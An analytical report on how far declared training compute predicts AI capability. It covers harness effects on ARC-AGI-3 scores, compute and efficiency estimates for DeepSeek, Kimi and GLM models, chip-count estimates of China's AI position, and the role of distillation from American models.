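GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, is the clearest recent example of how much surrounding software can affect a model's performance. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports same-day best scores of 62.7 percent with one set of software and 99.9 percent with another.

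ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, calls such software a harness. Its Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, these features carried its hidden reasoning over from one request to the next and condensed long conversations to make room for more.

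| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The amount of reasoning made a difference of 45 points with the Standard harness but hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

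More capable runs did not always cost more. In the Standard harness, the maximum-effort run cost about $26,000, while the run without reasoning cost about $50,000. The 99.9 percent run cost about $19,000. State A therefore could not assume that State B's best results would be too expensive to use widely.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in a model earlier than Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's low scores had puzzled the company. Retaining the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations tripled the scores.

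Better training still made a large difference. TNW reports that Sol scored 7.8 percent in the Standard harness, about 55 points below Astra in the same harness. Many news reports, including one by TNW, compared Sol's 7.8 percent with Astra's 99.9 percent, which combines the effect of a better model with the effect of a different harness. State A could easily make the same mistake with scores that State B publishes.

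ARC-AGI-3 may exaggerate the effect of keeping earlier reasoning, because its games are long and a player that forgets what it has learned does badly. Keeping earlier reasoning would matter much less on a test of short, separate questions. An attack on a defended network is more like the long games, since the attacker has to remember what it has found and change its plans.

### What State B could declare

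State B could declare its compute for pre-training and reinforcement learning separately, so that State A could at least see when the balance between them had changed. If State B started from another developer's model, it could name that model and include its compute. Otherwise, the declaration for a model like Composer 2.5 would leave out the pre-training that its later training built on. Training data written by a larger model is harder to account for, and Epoch AI leaves open whether the larger model's compute should count towards the smaller one's.

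State A could not tell from a compute figure how well State B's reinforcement learning works. It would need the success rates during training, and it would learn about other abilities only if State B tested for them.

Improvements made after the declaration are a bigger problem because they can require so little compute. Suppose State B declares a 10²⁶ FLOP model and later fine-tunes it with 0.1 percent as much compute, or 10²³ FLOP. At the speeds Epoch AI assumes for reinforcement learning, 10,000 H100 chips could do this in 14 to 56 hours. A site of that size is about the smallest that satellites reliably detect, and two days of unusual activity there would be easy to miss. Davidson and colleagues suggest leaving a safety margin for such improvements when judging whether a model is dangerous.

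Reasoning effort, repeated attempts and surrounding software depend on how State B uses the model after training, so State A can't determine them from a declaration about training. The number of chips State B owns limits how many long attempts it can run at once, and State A may be able to estimate that limit. But Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of capability falls quickly, so the limit loosens over time.

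State A can also measure some of these effects itself. It could give its own models a power-grid test twice, first with simple software and one attempt, then with the best software it can build and thousands of attempts, and add the difference in scores to its estimate for State B. The result would depend on how well State A's engineers build that software. If they had tested Astra only in the Standard harness, they would have missed more than a third of the games' total score.

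## Models that scored near the frontier with little compute

A few developers, most of them Chinese, have trained models that score close to the best with a small fraction of the usual compute. These models are useful tests of State A's method because outsiders know both their compute and their scores. The test predicts each model's score from the scores of other models from about the same time whose compute is known, adjusting for the difference in compute and for improvements in methods since their release. It then compares the prediction with the actual score.

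The scores below are from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and change a little whenever Epoch AI adds test results. The adjustments assume that a tenfold increase in compute adds 9 points and that efficiency improves sixfold each year, which is worth 7 points a year. Both assumptions come from the same calculation by Ho and colleagues.

### The compute and cost of DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives enough detail to calculate the pre-training compute in two ways. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

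C = 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The second way starts from chip time. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million hours of pre-training on H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. At a rated speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, those hours could deliver at most 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This matches the first figure if the chips ran at 34 percent of their rated speed, which is plausible for a well-run cluster.

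An inspector who knew only the chip-hours and assumed the chips ran at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed would estimate 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 17 percent too high. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles about twice as fast. Applying the same 40 percent to the 8-bit speed would give 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than double the true figure.

V3's advertised cost of about $6 million is its total of 2.788 million chip-hours, including later training, multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure excludes salaries and data, and DeepSeek states that it also excludes earlier research and trial runs. *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* cites an analysis by Nathan Lambert that puts the full cost much higher.

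*Rethinking LLM Advancement* puts the training of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest Llama 3 model, at 30.84 million H100 hours, which would cost about $62 million at the same rental rate. V3 was therefore about 11 times cheaper to train than a similar model, rather than hundreds of times cheaper.

R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, is V3 with further training to reason at length. Applying the parameters-and-tokens formula to that stage requires knowing how much text the model generated during it. Epoch AI lists a total of 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1. Epoch's earlier, higher estimate for the reasoning stage would raise the total to 3.9 × 10²⁴, but the difference corresponds to less than half a point on the index.

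### How far V3 and R1 beat the trend

V3 scored 133.1 on the index and R1 scored 139.9. The table shows what State A would have predicted from each of three contemporaries:

| Starting from | Compute (FLOP) | Its score | Prediction for V3 | Prediction for R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 129.1 | 122.5 | 123.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (September 2024) | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 129.4 | 127.9 | 128.6 |
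| Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 127.5 | 125.0 | 125.7 |

Even after allowing for better methods, the predictions were 5 to 11 points below V3's actual score. V3 performed as if DeepSeek had used 4 to 15 times as much compute. That error is large but not extraordinary, because in the sample that Mertens and colleagues studied, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency would get roughly six times as much from its compute as a typical model.

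R1 scored 11 to 17 points above the predictions, equivalent to using 18 to 70 times as much compute. Most of the difference between R1 and V3 must come from the reasoning training, which added almost 7 points for about 6 percent more compute. None of the three contemporaries had such training, so State A's curve would not have shown its effect.

Other developers soon reached similar scores with similar compute:

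| Model | Released | Compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 139.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | April 2025 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 130.6 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 139.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, updated | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
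| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Llama 4 Scout was trained with slightly more compute than R1 and came out three months later, but scored 9 points lower. People remember R1 because it did so well, and a test that included only famous successes would understate how well compute predicts capabilities.

### Models of 2026

DeepSeek published the size and training data of its next generation of models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which works out to 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which works out to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

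The training compute estimate is less certain for the model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which followed in September. The model uses 8 billion parameters per token when processing a prompt and 16 billion when generating text, and DeepSeek trained it on 45 trillion tokens. That gives 2.2 × 10²⁴ or 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, depending on which parameter count is used. The higher figure is probably right, because the model has to predict every token during training, as it does when generating text.

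DeepSeek tested the pre-trained versions of these models under the same conditions. The scores are percentages:

| Model | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU-Pro | MATH | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3.2 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 65.5 | 60.5 | 28.3 |
| V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 68.3 | 57.4 | 30.1 |
| V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 73.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| V4.1-Flash | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 74.1 | 61.1 | 42.3 |

DeepSeek considers V4.1-Flash roughly equal to V4-Pro overall, although V4.1-Flash used less than half the compute. If compute efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 2.1 over the five months between the two models. The actual factor was 2.2, so that rate of improvement would account for almost all of the saving. However, V4.1-Flash scored 13 points lower than V4-Pro on SimpleQA Verified, which tests recall of obscure facts.

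The fairest contemporary model to compare with Kimi K2.5 is gpt-oss-120b, which also reasons at length and had nearly the same training compute. The prediction based on gpt-oss-120b is 144.8, and Kimi K2.5 scored 3.4 points higher. The prediction based on GPT-5 is 143.8, but Epoch AI describes its figure for GPT-5's compute as speculative.

GLM-5, which the Chinese developer Zhipu released in February 2026, came even closer to the trend. *GLM-5* (2026) lists 40 billion active parameters, and Zhipu's release announcement gives 28.5 trillion training tokens, which together imply 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. Starting from gpt-oss-120b, State A would have predicted a score of 145.7, and GLM-5 scored 146.6.

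V4-Flash comes closest to a small model that is strong on a narrow skill, though it is small only in the parameters it uses per token. Starting from gpt-oss-120b again, State A would have expected a score of about 143. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash, on its longest reasoning setting, matches GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on reasoning tests, and those two models score about 154 on the index. V4-Flash is much weaker at recalling facts, and it trails V4-Pro on the hardest tasks that involve using software. A forecast could therefore be about right on its general ability and still underestimate its reasoning by the equivalent of a factor of 15 in compute.

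Outsiders cannot run the test on many of the strongest models. Epoch AI gives no training compute for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, it had not disclosed the number of active parameters or the training data, according to *kimi k3 reveals how a giant frontier ai model works*. The model card, *Kimi K3*, now gives 104 billion active parameters. Training a model of that size would take 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP with 15 trillion tokens, or 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with 45 trillion.

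### Better methods

Part of V3's advantage comes from using fewer parameters per token than Llama 3.1 405B, 37 billion against 405 billion. DeepSeek and Meta trained the two models on almost the same number of tokens, so the difference in parameters used per token accounts for nearly all the difference in compute. V3 has more parameters in total, but its design uses only some of them for each token.

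A mixture-of-experts design explains only part of V3's gain over the trend. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the design's advantage over an ordinary transformer at about a factor of two, but V3 beat the trend by a factor of at least four. Better data and many smaller improvements presumably account for much of the rest.

Developers have kept finding such improvements. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) describes Moonshot's finding that adding experts to a model lowers its loss at the same compute. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Muon, a newer optimiser, clearly beats the usual one at equal compute and model size. Moonshot claims on its Kimi site that Kimi K3 turns compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, which came out a year earlier.

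DeepSeek attributes most of V4.1-Flash's post-training gains to better practice tasks and data, since it used no new algorithm at that stage.

V3's 8-bit arithmetic, one of its best-known innovations, made training cheaper by letting each chip do more operations per second. It did not reduce the number of operations, so it does not help explain the model's scores.

### Compute that the figures leave out

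DeepSeek could in principle have used more compute than it declared, but this would explain V3's scores only if it used at least four times as much. DeepSeek released the model, so anyone can count its parameters, but outsiders can't verify the number of training tokens. DeepSeek would therefore have had to train V3 on nearly 60 trillion tokens instead of the declared 14.8 trillion.

DeepSeek seems unlikely to have used more compute for R1 than it declared. By Epoch AI's figures, Alibaba and OpenAI later reached R1's level with less than 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the declared compute was evidently enough for a good developer to reach that level.

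Developers use trial runs to find an efficient training recipe, although the trial runs don't themselves make the finished model more capable. A declaration that covers only the final run therefore leaves out much of the research that made that run efficient.

Post-training compute is also easy to miss. Epoch AI lists the same compute for the April and July versions of Qwen3-235B, although the later one scores 6 points higher. Alibaba must have done additional training, and the figure probably doesn't include it. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as maths and coding, then trained one model to imitate them all. The calculation from active parameters and pre-training tokens covers none of this post-training. This omission doesn't affect the comparison of pre-trained models above, but it does affect comparisons that use V4-Flash's reasoning results.

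Some models also make up for less training by using more tokens on each question. Du Zheng and colleagues found that a DeepSeek model used 23 times as many tokens as an OpenAI model to get roughly the same result, according to *China is having another AI moment*, a June 2026 Economist article carried by Hindustan Times.

### Public and private tests

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that training for the test inflates newer models' scores. Such training is harder when the questions stay secret. Håvard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, told The Economist that Chinese developers appear to "teach to the test", possibly unwittingly. According to the article, he found that Chinese models trail American ones by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten months on private ones.

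Tveit Ihle's own analysis, *how far behind are open models*, compares open models with closed ones on nine public and eight private tests. It measures the time from when a closed model first reaches a certain score, usually a multiple of 5 percent, to when an open model first reaches the same score. R1, for example, passed several scores that OpenAI's o1-preview had reached 4.3 months earlier. The analysis has about 110 of these measurements. When he repeated it with only Chinese open models, the results since mid-2024 were about the same.

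Some of the difference between public and private tests may have other causes. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and the hosted versions can perform slightly worse. Some "private" tests are only partly private. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems, and this could make closed models look better. The tests also measure different skills, and all three reasoning tests are private.

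Later results are mixed. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about seven months behind the frontier on WeirdML, a private test of unusual programming tasks that Tveit Ihle runs. It was a year behind on SimpleBench, which tests common sense with trick questions. But The Economist also reports that GLM-5.2 beat GPT-5.5, which was only two months old, on a new exam on office work that Zhipu could not have prepared for.

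OpenAI's models gained about 8 points on the index between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, or about a point a month. At that rate, if public tests understate a Chinese model's lag by four months, they inflate its score by roughly 4 points. That could explain all of Kimi K2.5's advantage over the prediction from GPT-5, but not all of V3's or R1's. The actual effect is probably smaller, because the index already includes some private tests.

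DeepSeek's own figures suggest that its recent gains do not come only from practice for tests. It measured loss per byte of text on internal documents, private code and academic material, and V4.1-Flash had lower loss than V4-Pro on every set. However, only DeepSeek can repeat that measurement.

For the power grid, a model's cyber ability matters more than its scores on general tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models' lag in cyber ability at six to seven months, closer to their lag on public tests than on private ones. A model that lags can still do harm. In an experiment described on the same page, GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before the fixed version reached users.

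### Learning from stronger models

DeepSeek could also learn from the stronger models ahead of it. *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* notes that imitating is easier than going first, and that V3 came out almost two years after GPT-4, the model it was catching up with.

DeepSeek certainly distilled from its own models. It trained V3 partly on the outputs of an early R1-type model, and it built R1 on V3. V3's compute total does not include the compute for those outputs. But DeepSeek reports only 5,000 chip-hours of post-training for V3, so most of V3's ability must have come from pre-training.

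Copying from OpenAI does not fully explain R1. OpenAI showed users only a short summary of o1's reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected the full text and trained on it. DeepSeek could still have used o1's answers, and it knew from o1's release that this kind of training worked. American developers have accused Chinese ones of large-scale copying, but nobody could determine from a compute figure whether they are right.

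Better methods seem to be the most important of the four explanations for V3 and R1, because other developers later got similar results with similar compute. The remaining difference for Kimi K2.5 is small enough that any one of the four could explain it.

### What the exceptions do to a forecast

These cases rule out using compute to make a point estimate of a model's capabilities. GPT-4.5 came out a month after R1 and scored 137.7, slightly below R1, although Epoch AI estimates that it used about 100 times as much training compute. A forecast for R1 based on GPT-4.5 would have been about 20 points too low, the same as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

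The cases do not show that compute has stopped mattering. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with almost four times as much compute as V4-Flash, a model of the same generation, and V4-Pro scored higher on 22 of the 24 tests that DeepSeek reports for the pre-trained models. The developers known for doing well with little compute have also been adding more whenever they can. V4-Pro took about three times as much compute as V3, and Kimi K3 uses more than three times as many parameters per token as K2.

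The size of State A's error depends mostly on which earlier model it starts from. Suppose Moonshot had declared only Kimi K2.5's training compute, 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Starting from Llama 3.1 405B, State A would have predicted a score of 132, 16 points too low even after adding a year and a half of efficiency gains. Starting from DeepSeek-V3.2, the most efficient comparable model then available, it would have predicted 148.8 and been off by less than a point.

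## Estimates of China's position made from its compute

American analysts already infer China's AI capability from its compute. They have no declarations of training compute, so they count chips. They compare China's total with America's, convert the ratio into a lead in months, and adjust for anything else that might help China keep up. Outsiders can check the result because most Chinese developers release models that anyone can test.

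### Counting China's chips

In April 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk published two estimates of China's AI compute. *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates supply by adding up the chips that Chinese firms have bought, smuggled, made at home or rented through foreign cloud services. The other, by Nick Corvino, estimates demand by working out how much compute China would need to train and run its models. The two authors compared results only after finishing, and both had arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly an eighth of the world's AI compute.

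The supply-side count has a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Its parts vary a lot in quality:

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 16% |
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 | 5% |
| Chips smuggled in 2025 | 312,000 | 11% |
| Chinese-made chips and remote access (the remainder) | About 1.9 million | 67% |

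The figure for legal purchases is the most certain, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. The smuggling figure is much less certain. For 2024 it comes from the think tank CNAS, whose own range is 17,500 to 780,000 chips. ChinaTalk names smuggling and remote access as the two biggest sources of error. It is confident that the total is right to within an order of magnitude, but "would be shocked" if it were much more accurate than that. The agreement between the two counts is encouraging, but it could be luck because both are uncertain.

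H100-equivalents also leave out some differences between chips, because they reflect only peak speed. China bought about 1.5 million of NVIDIA's H20 chips, which count as just 224,000 H100s, although the H20 is arguably better than the H100 for running a finished model. By contrast, the unit overstates how useful Huawei's chips are for training. Training spreads the work over many chips, which sit idle if data moves between them too slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the network Huawei developed to link its chips has less than half the bandwidth of NVIDIA's.

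Much of China's compute is abroad. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes renting as China's biggest channel for American chips, with most of the rented capacity in Southeast Asia. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) report in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that the White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on NVIDIA chips in Thailand. If so, a count of every chip in China would have missed the compute used to train the country's best model at the time.

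A US rule has restricted this kind of renting from overseas data centres since 19 November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that Zhipu has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. The April counts may therefore overstate what Chinese firms can use now.

### From a compute ratio to a lead in months

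The most developed estimate of China's AI position based on its compute comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. ChinaTalk described it in December 2026. The top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. IFP infers from how capability has grown with compute that this gap should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates that Chinese labs recover about 6.5 of those months by distilling American models.

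The first step is easy to test. Suppose both countries have equally good methods and China always has a sixteenth of the compute. China's best model then matches the American frontier as it stood some time ago, and the lead is the time in which effective compute grows 16-fold:

T = ln R / ln(c · g)

The lead in years is T = ln R / ln(c × g), where R is the compute ratio, c is the factor by which compute grows each year and g is the factor by which efficiency improves each year. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. A compute ratio of 16 then gives a lead of ln 16 / ln 15, or 1.02 years (about 12 months). IFP's figure of 13 months would follow from growth of about 13-fold a year, so its conversion is reasonable.

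The estimated lead depends on g, the yearly gain in efficiency, which nobody knows well. With compute still growing fivefold a year, the lead would be 14 months if efficiency doubled each year, 10 months if it rose sixfold, and 7 months if it rose 20-fold, as MIRI expects for developers who are catching up. There is a good case for using MIRI's rate because China is catching up, but that rate already includes what followers gain by training on stronger models. An analyst who also subtracted 6.5 months for distillation would count that gain twice and conclude that China was less than a month behind.

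R is no more certain, because it depends on whose compute the analyst compares. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gave the US 74 percent of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14 percent. Fist and colleagues, writing for IFP in August 2026, put the American advantage at tenfold in the compute each country can access and 50- to 100-fold in what each produces. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, these ratios imply very different leads:

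| What the analyst compares | Ratio | Implied lead |
|---|---|---|
| National shares of compute (Federal Reserve) | 5 | 7 months |
| Compute each country can access (Fist and colleagues) | 10 | 10 months |
| Compute of the top labs (IFP, described by ChinaTalk) | 16 | 12 months |
| Compute each country produces (Fist and colleagues) | 50–100 | 17–20 months |

Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a range almost as wide by himself, saying that American labs had one to two orders of magnitude more compute than Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

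These figures could all be correct. If a few American labs control most of their country's compute while China's is spread over more firms, the ratio between the top labs will be larger than the ratio between the countries. But the two ratios are easy to confuse. ChinaTalk applies the 16-fold figure to the top labs, while 80,000 Hours applies it to the US and China as a whole.

### The observed gap

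Chinese models have trailed the American frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. A forecast from the 16-fold ratio alone would therefore have put China five or six months further behind than it was, and underestimating a rival is the more dangerous error for a government.

The observed gap is also rough. In the scores published with that average, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored higher when it came out in April, so DeepSeek was about seven and a half months behind. But the confidence interval for V3.2 runs from 141.0 to 147.2. American models had reached the bottom of that range by January 2025 and reached the top in July, so this model's lag could be anything from five months to ten or more.

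The estimated gap also depends on whether it is measured from a model's announcement or its public release. Epoch AI uses public release, but OpenAI had already announced o3 in December 2024, and counting from then puts V3.2 more than 11 months behind. ChinaTalk thinks release dates understate the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. It would add about two months to the estimated lead.

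That correction is plausible, but it conflicts with the rest of the estimate. If compute alone implies a gap of 13 months and the true gap is nine, distillation and every other kind of help can account for only four months. Yet ChinaTalk accepts IFP's figure of 6.5 months for distillation and suspects that the total is higher.

The Federal Reserve's ratio causes a different problem because it implies a seven-month lead with no distillation, the same as the average Epoch AI observed. An analyst who had started from that ratio would have found no discrepancy to explain.

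### How distillation carries ability without compute

To distil a rival's model, a developer needs only the model's answers to its questions. CNAS (2026) points out that the developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask.

Copying saves the most compute on skills that come from reinforcement learning, because a follower can collect the successful attempts without running the failed ones. American firms now use more than half of their compute for this and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

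Very little of this would show up in a compute declaration. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into another model. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the rule C = 6ND gives 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a four-thousandth of what it took to train R1. DeepSeek did this with several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, and the results show how much ability came across:

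| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI interprets these scores as a several-fold saving in pre-training compute on GPQA Diamond and a saving of several orders of magnitude on MATH. It distrusts the larger figure because the two differ so much, but thinks a several-fold saving is plausible across broader sets of tests. Some of the evidence comes from Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best other open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only part of its training method.

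IFP's estimate is similar. 80,000 Hours likens recovering half of a 13-month lead to having four times as many chips, since four is the square root of 16. The agreement is weaker evidence because both estimates draw on the R1 experiments. DeepSeek was also distilling its own model and had all of its reasoning, whereas American labs now hide their models' reasoning.

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Joachim Schaeffer (2026) list distillation among several American contributions to Chinese models, along with smuggled chips, espionage and training environments bought from American suppliers. ChinaTalk calls the combined effect "drafting", after cyclists who ride in a leader's slipstream. Sometimes a follower can catch up just by waiting, because practice tasks and data that frontier labs buy at a premium often sell for much less months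 later.

### How much Chinese labs have distilled

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence that Chinese developers distil American models. In February 2026 it described more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, through over 24,000 accounts, that it judged to be distillation by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these exchanges and concentrated on coding. Toner (2026) summarised the disclosure in testimony to the US Senate and noted that OpenAI and Google had reported similar activity. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba accounted for 151 million exchanges.

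Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens from Claude. If Alibaba's exchanges were of similar length, it would have collected over a trillion tokens, almost 300 times the number it took to distil R1.

These numbers measure how much the firms queried Claude, not how much their models improved. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the impact of the campaigns disclosed in February as very mixed, and notes that outsiders don't know how much the labs used Claude beyond those campaigns. Anthropic also competes with these firms and wants Congress to make large-scale distillation illegal.

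According to Tom's Hardware, several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) also argues that outputs from a stronger model give reasoning training a good start but are far from the main driver of Chinese progress. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned the company's AI division from distilling anyone else's models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, one reported motive was to avoid trouble with the White House, and another was the belief that copying Claude could narrow the gap but would hardly let ByteDance overtake it. The article also cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that some labs did distil from Claude to save time.

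Distillation does occur, but its extent is disputed. Saif Khan, who contributed to IFP's August report, told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. His claim fits the IFP estimate but isn't independent of it.

### Which shortcuts narrow the gap

Chinese labs might also make up for having fewer chips by inventing better methods. Epoch AI's Anson Ho argues that a better method can do this only if it helps labs with little compute more than labs with a lot. A method that helps both equally would leave a tenfold gap unchanged.

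He doubts that invention passes this test. Scarcity does push labs to use compute more efficiently, and DeepSeek has made well-known savings, but finding new methods takes experiments, which need compute. The richest labs can also pay for the best researchers. Some methods save more at larger scale, which also favours labs with more chips.

Copying published or leaked methods takes fewer resources than inventing them, and can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. However, rich labs also copy from poor ones, especially when the poor ones publish their models. Even a lab that immediately understood a new method would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep making progress during that time.

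Distillation is the only shortcut that clearly favours the follower, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Ho guesses that it makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but doesn't close it. He would be surprised if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities.

This limit also means an analyst can't treat compute and distillation as separate items and subtract one from the other. Fist and colleagues point out that the smaller a Chinese model is relative to its American teacher model, the less it gains from distillation. Taking chips away from China would therefore also reduce how much it gains from distillation.

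### How far to trust the estimate

IFP starts with a 13-month lead and subtracts 6.5 months for distillation, which almost matches the observed gap of seven months. According to ChinaTalk, IFP calibrated distillation's share on evidence such as the R1 experiments and did not choose it to match the gap, which would have made the agreement prove nothing. But that evidence is scarce enough to support a wide range of values. At the growth rate IFP's conversion implies, a twofold saving from distillation is worth about 3 months and a tenfold saving about 11, so the predicted gap could be anywhere from 2 to 10 months. Because that range is so wide, the match with the observed gap is only a weak test of the estimate.

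IFP's estimates have also changed. In August, Fist and colleagues put the American lead at about eight months and cited an industry estimate that stopping distillation would add seven more, for a total of about 15 months from a tenfold compute advantage. The later estimate gives a shorter lead of 13 months, despite a larger compute advantage of 16-fold.

A more basic limitation is that a model's training compute depends on how much of the country's chip stock its developer controls and sets aside for the run, not on the size of the whole stock. If China could link all 2.8 million H100-equivalents and run them at 40 percent of their rated speed, they would complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about a day, and Kimi K2.5's training run in under an hour and a half. Labs also need chips to serve users, and Epoch AI finds that they spend most of their compute on experiments.

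Among individual models, training compute and capability are only loosely related. According to Epoch AI's figures, some of which are speculative, GPT-5 used about 16 times the training compute of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which happens to match the ratio between the top labs. But GPT-5 used only about four times as much as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which scored about the same as Kimi K2 Thinking. Grok 4 used about 120 times as much as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored just over 2 points higher.

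The national estimate is still closer to the truth than many forecasts for single models. An error of five months corresponds to a factor of about three in effective compute, whereas R1 exceeded its forecasts by a factor of 18 to 70. A comparison of national frontiers uses the best model from several labs, so one lab's failed run or lucky recipe matters less. A chip count can be useful to a state that wants to know roughly how far behind its rival is, but it is much less useful for judging the particular model the state is worried about.

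Events since the summer of 2026 could provide a better test. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If distillation is worth 6.5 months and the defences hold, the gap should grow towards 13 months as Chinese labs replace their current models. ChinaTalk doubts the defences will hold completely, because resellers offer access to Claude through foreign accounts and the steps a model takes when it writes code stay visible even if its reasoning is hidden.

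Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the gap could reach nine months. The US restricted chip rentals during the same period, so IFP's account of distillation and a chip shortage at Chinese labs would explain a wider gap equally well.

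## Whether declared compute sets an upper limit on capability

State A would benefit from knowing what State B's model can't do, and may not need to know exactly what it can do. If no model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could break into a defended network, State A could stop worrying about any honestly declared run of that size. Several proposed international agreements rely on a similar idea and would ban training runs above a fixed amount of compute.

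Such a limit could mean any of three things:

1. No method could do better with that much compute.
2. No known method does better.
3. Few of the models tested so far have done better.

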